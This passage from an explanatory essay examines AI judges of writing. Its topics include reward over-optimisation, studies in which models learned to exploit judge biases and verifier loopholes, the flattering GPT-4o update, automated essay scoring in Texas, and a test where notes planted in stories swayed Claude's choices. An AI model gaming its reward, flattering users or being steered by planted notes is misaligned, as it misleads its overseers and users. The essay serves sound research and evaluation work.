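| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | +2.5 | +2 | +1 | +1.7 |
| 1/4 | +5.0 | +4 | +2 | +2.4 |
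| 1/6 | +7.5 | +6 | +3 | +1.7 |
| 1/8 | +10.0 | +8 | +4 | 0.0 |

The judge's score keeps rising, but the benefit to readers peaks in the second row and is gone by the last. Testing the judge on the original drafts would have given little warning of this. Only about 2% of those drafts are florid enough to bother anyone, so the judge still picks the draft readers prefer about 84% of the time.

Researchers call it over-optimisation when training keeps raising a model's reward but makes its output worse, or reward hacking when the model has found a specific fault in the judge. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI saw over-optimisation in 2020 when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. People liked the summaries more at first, but less as the model's reward kept rising.

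In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect systematically. Human verdicts were too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. When they optimised against a small model, its scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. When they optimised by choosing the best of *n* drafts, the large model's score followed *d*(*α* − *βd*), which peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Here *d* measures the distance from the starting model, and *α* and *β* depend on the small reward model. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

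The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that such a decline is often inevitable, even when a developer optimises only while the model is answering, without retraining it.

### A bias added on purpose

Researchers seldom know an AI judge's biases exactly, so it is hard to tell when a model has begun to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias themselves, in nearly the same way as the floridness example. One AI judge scored each response against a rubric. A second added 0.5 if the response had a feature that the rubric did not ask for, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total and recorded the two scores separately.

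The experiments covered four features on each of two collections of requests, one of general instructions and one of health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus. In those runs, the total score then kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The table shows how the models trained on health questions later did on three tests.

| Training | Health questions | Writing | Arena-Hard |
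| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.8 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Rubric alone | 47.4 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| Rubric and bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Rubric and bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Rubric and bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 3.3 | 8.5 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving the model worse at health questions than before training. The writing scores are harder to interpret because they fell even without a bonus.

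Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares answers in pairs, missed two of the three biases. It did worse still with the models trained on general instructions. The self-praising model scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus, although it followed instructions much less well (23.7 against 33.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that its habits happened to suit the Arena-Hard judge. A developer who uses one AI judge to check another's work could easily miss the problem.

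On general instructions, the model began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116, the one for formatting at step 301 and the one for self-praise at step 478. It tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature often appeared in good answers early in training, presumably because it picked up the feature while learning to answer well. Vivid imagery often accompanies good prose, so a model trained on writing might start overdoing it quite early.

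### Accuracy doesn't predict exploitation

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that decide whether an answer to a maths problem matches the correct one. Some of these judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers defined the "exposure" of each such loophole as how often the starting model wrote that kind of answer multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all twelve of the main training runs that ended in exploitation, the model first exploited the loophole with the highest exposure. The loophole that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

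A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the model's absurd answers.

Lyu and colleagues first had to train the model on examples of these answers. Without that training, only 19 of about 175,000 responses contained one, and no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. This is reassuring about bizarre loopholes but less reassuring about taste, because nearly every draft is florid to some degree and a judge can reward floridness from the start.

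### Training on judges of creative writing

*Writing-Zero* and similar projects have trained models on AI verdicts about creative writing, with some gains. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) had an AI judge give each text a pass or fail, and trained a small model on the results. The model's texts were rated excellent 92.4%, 96.6% and 95.0% of the time on three measures, ahead of much larger models such as GPT-4o. Training on a reward model's finer scores generally worked less well. But each text is rated separately, so the excellence rate could stay high even if every text had acquired the same mannerism.

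*Writing-Zero* (2025) gives an example of such a mannerism. It compared a model trained with a reward model that gives a single number to one trained with a judge that writes out an assessment. For each, it measured the length of the responses and of any needless explanation or self-praise at the end.

| Training | Whole response | Needless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of examples | 1,251 | 125 |
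| Reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Judge that writes assessments | 1,292 | 58 |

The model trained with the reward model learned to explain and praise its own work at length. Even without the explanations, its texts were about 18% longer than those of the model trained on the written assessments. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole difference. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also uses a judge that gives its reasons, on the grounds that a score alone doesn't show a model why one story is better than another.

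The best evidence from human readers comes from two experiments described earlier, in which a reward model chose among finished drafts. Professional writers clearly preferred the revisions that Chakrabarty and colleagues' model scored highest, but crowd workers chose Fein and colleagues' top-ranked story of 64 over the bottom-ranked one only 57% of the time. In the floridness example, the top draft of 64 would be better than the bottom one nearly every time. No judge could match that rate with human readers, because their tastes differ, but 57% is still only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

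A likely reason is that Chakrabarty and colleagues' model was trained on writers' edits of AI drafts and then scored more AI drafts, whereas Fein and colleagues' model was trained on votes on human stories, so AI stories were new to it. Training creates the same difficulty for any judge, because the more the model being trained changes, the less its texts resemble the ones the judge learned from. Choosing among drafts is also a milder test than training, since the model that writes them never learns from the scores.

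### Did GPT-5 learn to impress other models?

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, made the best-known argument that this has already happened in a commercial model. In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that its fiction was often incoherent. He argued that OpenAI had optimised the model to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people could make sense of it.

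To test the judging half of this claim, Heilig asked GPT models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes a later version of the experiment, which started with a plain text about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. Heilig then made the text stranger by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were almost pure nonsense, with phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on.

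The result held from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest model when the article appeared in March 2026. Heilig noticed that GPT had started to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, OpenAI had addressed the examples more than the underlying preference. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' rating of it.

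Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, agreed that such nonsense could bypass a model's judgment, but doubted that people are very different. Some readers admire prose they can't follow. Heilig's test would be more informative if people rated the same texts without knowing their source, because the AI judge's error is the gap between its ratings and theirs.

*What is Good?* (2026) complicates the idea that fancy words alone impress an AI judge. In the study, a DeepSeek model scored literary passages that had been damaged in different ways. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only slightly, while breaking up the sentence structure lowered them most. The model may have recognised some of the passages, which would have kept their scores higher. The two findings can also both be true, since a judge might value the structure of real literature and still be impressed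 by a three-sentence text full of literary words.

The other half of Heilig's claim, that training on AI verdicts caused GPT-5's style, is much less certain. A model can favor the same style as a judge without having trained on its verdicts, because both learned from similar text. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, instead attributes the problem to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Switching to another version of GPT-5 with temperature at zero removed most of the "light nonsense", but this changed both the model and the setting, so it doesn't show which one made the difference.

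*GPT-5s Are Alive*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists better writing as one of GPT-5's two biggest gains, so not everyone thought the writing was bad. Heilig's experiment is good evidence that GPT models judge experimental prose unreliably, but weak evidence about how GPT-5 came to write as it does. OpenAI could test this more directly by training two copies of one model, one on AI verdicts and the other on people's, and having readers compare their stories blind.

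### The flattering GPT-4o update

People's approval can be just as bad a training target. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed the handling of memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting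 flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changing only the weights on the reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds two. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the split is 60% and 40%, flattery raises the reward by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, so training now encourages it.

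OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of them measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive numbers more and released the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same thing as the new reward. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

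The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people, so the failure came from optimising for approval rather than from using an AI judge. An AI judge trained to predict users' approval would have the same weakness. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which users give before they find out whether the advice was any good.

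### Rubrics, fresh verdicts and human checks

A detailed rubric gives the model a clearer target than general approval. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on rubric scores alone raised the health result from 42.8 to 47.4 and instruction-following from 31.7 to 33.3. But writing, which those rubrics weren't meant to cover, got slightly worse both times. A rubric also does little to correct the judge's biases, since every model that learned to seek a bonus was also scored against a rubric.

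Developers can add a rule for each fault they discover, such as a word limit or a ban on self-praise, but the maths experiments suggest that this may only replace one fault with another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one known loophole blocked, and each time the model exploited a different one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* similarly warns that every component added to a reward is something else for the model to exploit.

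Updating the judge during training addresses the cause more directly. In the floridness example, the original drafts contained too few very florid texts for the judge to learn that readers dislike them. Once training has made such texts common, new human verdicts would quickly teach it this. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that they updated their reward models about once a week with fresh human feedback, and that this improved their chatbots. The survey describes a newer method, Cooper, that trains the reward model and the language model together. For matters of taste, the new verdicts need to come from readers, because training a judge on its own verdicts can't correct the ones readers disagree with.

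Developers can also use human checks to decide when to stop training. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the model's metrics are good. Those checks come at the end of training, when faults are harder to fix. Readers could instead compare each new version of a model with the last one during training. In the floridness example, they would prefer the newer version until the penalty reached 1/4 and the older version after that, even though the judge's score kept rising.

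## What has happened where AI already grades people's writing?

In most of the cases so far, one machine judged text written by another. But when a machine grades a school essay, the mark affects the student who wrote it. Machines were grading school essays long before chatbots existed, so there is a record of how often their marks differ from human graders' marks, who appeals, and which writers are disadvantaged.

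### Automated scoring in Texas and England

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) traces automated essay scoring back more than fifty years. Early systems predicted human marks from features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, but anyone who knows the features can supply them without making an argument. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, worked with students on a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. A commercial scoring system gave one of them 5.4 out of 6.

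Texas adopted automated scoring in December 2023 for written answers in its state exam, STAAR. More than 21 other US states have used it, as have the GRE, GMAT and TOEFL, according to *STAAR and AI*, a page by ESC Region 13, a Texas education service centre. The Texas engine's developers train it on human marks for each question, so it resembles a reward model. It isn't a chatbot and takes no instructions.

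The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to score at least a quarter of the answers, and the human score always stands. These answers include a random sample and those that the scoring engine flags as unusual or scores with the least confidence. In spring 2024, people scored about 28% of 9.7 million answers in reading and English, according to the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. About a tenth of the essays got an automatic zero without going to a human scorer, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or largely copied the exam text.

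The table shows average agreement on essays, measured by weighted kappa and calculated from the agency's figures.

| Essays | Two people | The engine and a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Low engine confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The engine matched a human scorer about as well as another human did. The essays it gave low confidence ratings were also hard for people to mark, so one person's mark on them may differ from another's. Texas has at least two people read each of these essays, which helps. The engine's maker did this analysis, so an independent check would be valuable.

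In Texas, schools and parents can pay for a person to rescore an answer, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests on the reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

The engine had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people had given 42%. If people still scored only about a quarter of all answers, rescoring raised their scores roughly twice as often as the engine's. People get the hardest answers and schools choose which ones to appeal, so this doesn't show that people are worse scorers. It does suggest that the appeals reflect the difficulty of scoring essays as much as faults in the engine. In 2024, two people gave an essay the same score for its ideas only 60% to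 69% of the time, so a second reading will often change a score, whether a person or the engine gave it.

San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) also reports that scores changed for fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading exams. Nobody rechecked most of the answers, so this isn't the engine's error rate either. The agency says that marking every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

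England's exam regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker, a rule it restated in its January 2026 working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that the rules define an assessor as a person. Human examiners mark all written GCSE and A level exams, according to the official guide *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

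### Language models as essay graders

When a teacher pastes an essay into a chatbot for grading, the chatbot hasn't been trained on marked essays for that question. Mathew and colleagues tested six GPT and Llama models this way on three sets of essays. Each model received the question, the rubric and the essay, and returned a score with written feedback. The table compares the models with one human marker on 1,783 essays by American school pupils.

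| Second marker | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another person | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The best kappa was 0.20 on a second set of school essays and 0.34 on essays by university students learning English. All the models are old or small by current standards, but the newer ones did not consistently beat the older ones.

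Much of the gap comes from how the models used the scale. This type of kappa equals the correlation when two markers' scores have the same average and spread. Rescaling Llama 3's scores to match the human ones could therefore raise its kappa from 0.30 to about 0.57 without changing how it ranked the essays. The rest of the gap, from 0.57 to 0.72, reflects differences in ranking.

The models tended to give weak essays higher marks than people did, and strong essays lower marks. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because an essay that gets top marks from one person usually gets slightly lower marks from another. But when Mathew and colleagues read the essays with the largest disagreements, they also found a difference in standards. The models gave generous marks to short, thin essays that addressed the question, and took marks off well-developed essays for small spelling and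 punctuation errors that people had overlooked.

The models' feedback did at least match their scores, with more criticism for low-scoring essays and more praise for high-scoring ones. But Mathew and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models can reliably support essay scoring, because a pupil with an unfairly low mark would also get a list of faults that seems to justify it.

Training an AI grader on human marks makes its scores agree much more closely with official results. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained the open model Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays from two TOEFL questions, then tested it on 12,100 essays from eight other questions. Its agreement with the official results, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70. An earlier study got 0.39 on the same essays using GPT-3 without this training, although some of the improvement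 presumably comes from using a better model.

### First language and ethnicity

Gayed's main finding is that, within the same official band, the model scored writers with a European first language higher than writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The public collection gives each essay only a low, medium or high band, but the model gave scores in half-point steps up to 5. German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band, while Japanese and Korean speakers scored 0.34 below.

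This could be bias, or the bands could hide real differences between the groups. Far more of the European writers were in the high band, so those in the medium band may also have been nearer the top of it. The published share of each group in each band allows a rough estimate of this effect, assuming each group's official scores follow a bell curve.

| Official band | European lead in the model's scores | Lead expected from real differences |
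| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.21 | about 0 |
| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.1 |
| High | 0.30 | about 0.2 |

On this estimate, real differences explain most of the gap in the high band but much less of it in the other two. Errors in the official marks could explain some of the rest, but probably not all of it. The gap would mainly affect writers near a boundary between bands. Among essays officially in the low band, the model placed 52% of those by European writers in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by East Asian writers.

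The Texas figures look much better. On essays, the engine's average mark was within 0.04 standard deviations of the human average for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and white pupils, for poor pupils and for pupils still learning English. This comparison is cleaner than Gayed's because people and the engine marked the same essays on the same scale. However, the engine learned from human marks, so it would reproduce any bias in them. Ethnicity is also only a rough guide to dialect, which affected the scores given by some of the reward models discussed earlier.

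Removing names from essays may not prevent bias, because the writing itself gives clues about the writer's background. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), the model made larger scoring errors for non-native writers than for native writers when it had correctly guessed their first-language background. The errors for non-native writers were smaller when it guessed wrong.

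### Choosing the better of two scripts

Some schools use comparative judgement instead of mark schemes. A teacher sees two pupils' scripts and picks the better one. Each script is compared with several others, and a statistical model uses the results to place the scripts on a scale, much as a reward model learns scores from pairwise comparisons. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, says it gives more reliable results than marking against a scheme.

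The company tried replacing the teachers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. It asked the model for 398 judgments on 48 stories by ten-year-olds, and 23% of the decisions changed when the company swapped the order of the stories. The company contrasts this with its 37 million human decisions, of which 51% went to the piece on the left, but that figure doesn't measure how often teachers would change their decisions. A teacher who often changed their mind on a second look could still choose the left piece half the time.

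Order effects matter less here than in a single comparison, because a school can vary the order and each script is compared many times. Manipulation is harder to average out. When the company added to the instructions two invented experts who always favoured the story that teachers thought weaker, the model changed 75% of its decisions and then agreed with the teachers on only 15% of pairs. These figures imply that it had originally agreed with them on between 60% and 90% of pairs, depending on whether the 75% refers to all decisions or only to those that matched the teachers'.

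The company added a note to the end of one story saying that it was technically expert, and a note to the other saying that it was technically weak. The model reversed its choice and gave a plausible explanation that mentioned neither note. A pupil could try the same trick but would find it harder, because they can't edit a classmate's story. Newer models may also resist it better.

No More Marking concluded that a person has to stay involved. Comparative judgement makes this fairly easy, because teachers and an AI judge can split the comparisons for each script. If teachers make even a few comparisons per script, the school can check whether their choices and the AI's produce the same ranking, and reread any script on which they differ.

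### AI reviews of research papers

The largest trial with expert writers took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of 22,977 papers received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject, and they did not replace any human reviewer. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

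Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for finding technical errors, 0.61 higher for raising new points and 0.54 higher for suggesting improvements to presentation. They rated the AI reviews 0.38 points worse for dwelling on minor issues and 0.22 worse for making technical errors. 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

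Respondents chose whether to take part, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers. Authors may also have resented human reviews for recommending rejection, which the AI reviews could not do. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

The most common complaint was that the AI misjudged a paper's novelty and importance. When the organisers planted errors in published papers, the system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, meaning how much the work contributes. Deciding which papers to accept depends heavily on judging significance, so it was sensible to keep scores and recommendations out of the AI's reviews. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

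### Appeals, second marking and feedback

An appeal can correct one person's mark, but only if somebody suspects an error. Texas found a larger set of errors without waiting for appeals. Menchaca reported in September 2026 that an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams had given about 27,200 pupils extra credit for short typed answers, none of which the engine had graded. The changes raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts.

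Having people mark a random sample of essays a second time finds systematic errors better than appeals do, because the sample includes pupils who would never appeal. Texas has human marks for roughly 30,000 essays on each question, enough to detect an average difference between the engine and people of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. It also uses some of those marks to retrain the engine before the results become final. But sampling does little for pupils outside the sample whose essays the engine has marked wrongly, so an exam also needs appeals.

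AI feedback on a draft needs fewer safeguards than an AI's final mark, because the writer can reject it. If an AI judge gives too much weight to commas, a pupil who gets its comments before handing in an essay can fix the commas and ignore the rest. If the same judge sets the final mark, a pupil with a strong argument and a few misplaced commas loses points and may never learn why.

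## Do low stakes per verdict make the errors tolerable?

If an AI judge picks the worse of two condolence notes, the sender loses little and can still rewrite the note before sending it. The argument for tolerating such errors has three premises:

1. One wrong verdict on style costs very little.
2. People can notice errors and reverse them.
3. The alternatives are no evaluation at all, or human evaluation at a much higher price.

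A single verdict usually has low stakes when it concerns a draft, though not when it is an exam mark. But a developer who relies on an AI judge accepts all of its verdicts together.

The third premise is right about price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several AI judges give verdicts on the same 5,003 questions about texts such as learners' essays and chatbot replies. The cheapest judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are classifiers that return probabilities rather than text, and each cost about six cents for the whole set. Three fast, lower-priced language models each cost between about $2 and $20. A person who took a minute per verdict would need 83 hours, which would cost roughly $1,700 at $20 an hour.

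Picking at random among acceptable drafts can work nearly as well as using an AI judge. People can also judge a small sample themselves instead of having an AI judge everything.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because users see only the draft that won. The man with the condolence note may never learn that a better one existed. An editor who reads only the stories a judge has passed can't discover that it rejects good ones. Complaints are therefore much more likely to reveal bad writing that a judge accepted than good writing that it rejected.

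### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, defined low stakes precisely. A situation is low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much and only average behaviour does, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. This also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources.

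The attraction is that developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case. A system may do badly for a while when it meets new kinds of request, but its developers retrain it on those requests and it adapts before the losses grow large. Christiano's target is that the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, should be at most of the order of

ρ × *k* × √*T*

where

- ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well afterwards
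- *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

"Of the order of" leaves out a constant, which the example below sets to 1. The example assumes that a wrong verdict costs at most one cent and that retraining takes effect after 100 verdicts. The last column shows a different loss, from a slightly wrong objective that costs an average of 0.05 cents per verdict.

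| Verdicts | Loss if all are wrong | Christiano's bound | Loss from a wrong objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $100 | $100 | $5 |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 100 million | $1 million | $10,000 | $50,000 |

When the number of verdicts grows a hundredfold, the bound grows only tenfold, so the average loss per verdict shrinks towards zero. In the first row, the bound is no better than the worst case.

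The delay matters most when the judge gives many verdicts between retrainings. At 10,000 verdicts a day and one retraining a month, *k* is 300,000, and the bound would stay above the worst case for about 25,000 years. The developer can get a more useful figure by treating each month's verdicts as one large decision. The bound is then 29% of the worst case after a year and 9% after ten years. But each decision then carries the stakes of a whole month's verdicts, which may not be low.

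Christiano could justify the bound mathematically only for a simpler kind of learning problem than training a neural network. He expected something similar to hold for neural networks and said the experiments he knew of broadly fitted that expectation.

A bigger difficulty for judgments of taste is that the argument assumes developers can score each decision correctly once it has been made. Christiano knew this, and proposed the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. An AI judge of taste is supposed to supply that objective. If it overrates florid prose, retraining will make the writing model more florid, and the loss will grow in proportion to the number of verdicts, as in the last column, reaching five times the bound by 100 million verdicts. So the bound gives some reason to tolerate a model's early mistakes as it learns from a good judge, but no reason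 to tolerate a bad judge.

Christiano also warned that low stakes per decision don't make a situation safe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. Things could still go badly wrong if people couldn't understand those steps. In prose, each step might replace a sentence with a slightly smoother one, giving nobody a reason to object. He later added that a training method can't rely on the low-stakes assumption if the method itself raises the stakes.

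One reader later went much further, arguing that existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved and that finding a good objective, in Christiano's sense, was mostly solved too. That seems too strong for judgments of taste. Developers can correct faults they notice, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, and the claim is fairly plausible for average taste, which AI judges predict quite well. But the judges that matched trained annotators' verdicts at a rate close to chance would not have given a good objective to anyone who wanted an editor's taste.

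### Random and systematic errors

How much errors add up depends on whether they favor the same side. Suppose a judge compares a plain draft with a florid one in a million pairs, and each style deserves to win half of them.

The first judge gets 200,000 verdicts wrong, but each error is as likely to favour the plain draft as the florid one, so the errors nearly cancel. The number favouring florid drafts and the number favouring plain ones typically differ by √200,000, or about 450. The second judge gets only 20,000 verdicts wrong, or 2%, but every error favours the florid draft, so florid drafts win 20,000 more pairs than they should.

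| | First judge | Second judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong verdicts | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Agreement with the right verdict | 80% | 98% |
| Typical net shift towards one style | about 450 | 20,000 |

The second judge has a much better agreement rate but shifts the overall style about 45 times as far. A developer who chose on agreement rate alone would pick the judge that does more to change how people's chatbots write.

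Random errors cancel only in the total, though. The first judge gave 200,000 people the worse draft, ten times as many as the second judge did. If each bad draft costs its recipient a cent, the first judge's errors cost $2,000 in total and the second's cost $200. The second judge is therefore better for helping individual users pick a draft, and the first is better for ranking or training models, where only the total counts.

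AI judges' errors look far from random. On the learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, human raters put 36.3% of the scores in the top two of five levels. Two versions of Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. The Decider did much better and was about as accurate as the raters were against one another.

The judges also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three language models' answers on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. In 96% of cases, the models had given the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been unrelated. Some of these errors may be reasonable minority opinions. Of the 72 confident errors on texts rated by several people, 62 were on items that divided the raters. But even then, the judges would be taking the same side nearly every time.

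### Training on imperfect verdicts

Most evidence about how the two kinds of error affect training comes from mathematics and code, where researchers have an answer key and can add errors of a known kind. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their number.

If a judge rewards a share *a* of bad answers and rejects a share *b* of good ones, purely at random, the signal that the model learns from shrinks by a factor of

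*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

With 20% of each kind of error, *J* is 0.6, so the model still learns in the right direction but more slowly. When *J* reaches zero, the rewards carry no information. In one reviewed study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers *J* to 0.2. The model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards.

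Other models were less robust. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of its rewards. In another study, reversing the reward on 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. So although random errors usually do less damage than one would expect from their number, developers can't count on them being harmless.

Systematic errors can ruin training even when they are rare at first. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals while rewarding certain wrong answers. In one version, they gave full marks to any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write text that looked like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with correct rewards.

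Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less harm. The model added the word at the start and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving at 64.3% because nearly every answer, right or wrong, now earned the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a trigger word that the judge rewarded only half the time.

A bias toward replies that open with "Certainly" is a fair model of many biases in taste, since a polite opening is easy to add and fits any reply. Egashira and colleagues also found that the judge's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. But their tasks had right answers, so they could see at once when the model stopped improving. A developer training on tone would see only the judge's score, which would keep looking good.

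### One judge for many institutions

Verdicts also become linked when many organisations use the same judge. Suppose a writer sends a story to five magazines, each of which accepts a fifth of its submissions. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the story is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. If all five follow the same AI judge, the chance rises to 80%, even though each rejection is no more serious than before.

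Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenization". They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every institution rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In the magazine example that is 80/33, or about 2.4. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building systems on the same general model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

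Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual version of this worry fails for jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whatever method the firms use, because a firm that loses its first choice takes the next person on its list. The same would be true of magazines with a fixed number of pages, if each story can appear only once.

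The objection holds where there is a fixed pass mark instead of a fixed number of places. It also holds for prizes, since one actor can win every award in a season. Most verdicts on AI drafts are of these two kinds. A tone filter can block any number of messages, and the same stock phrase can win in a million conversations at once because the judge never has to move on to its second choice.

Using different AI models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice tests on which each question had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came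 from different companies.

The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to screen applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews at all. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%, and if they had all used one model, it would have been 75%. Some of the 20% may have been rejected by every firm because they were unsuitable.

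Kim and colleagues also ran a version in which each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. In that version, a shared model was better for the applicants who found work, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose their preferred employer. This benefit depended on the limit on places, which most uses of AI judges lack.

A shared judge may also lower quality. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the one each firm used before. When firms judge separately, one may spot a good candidate whom another missed. The paper suggests the same could happen with hit songs.

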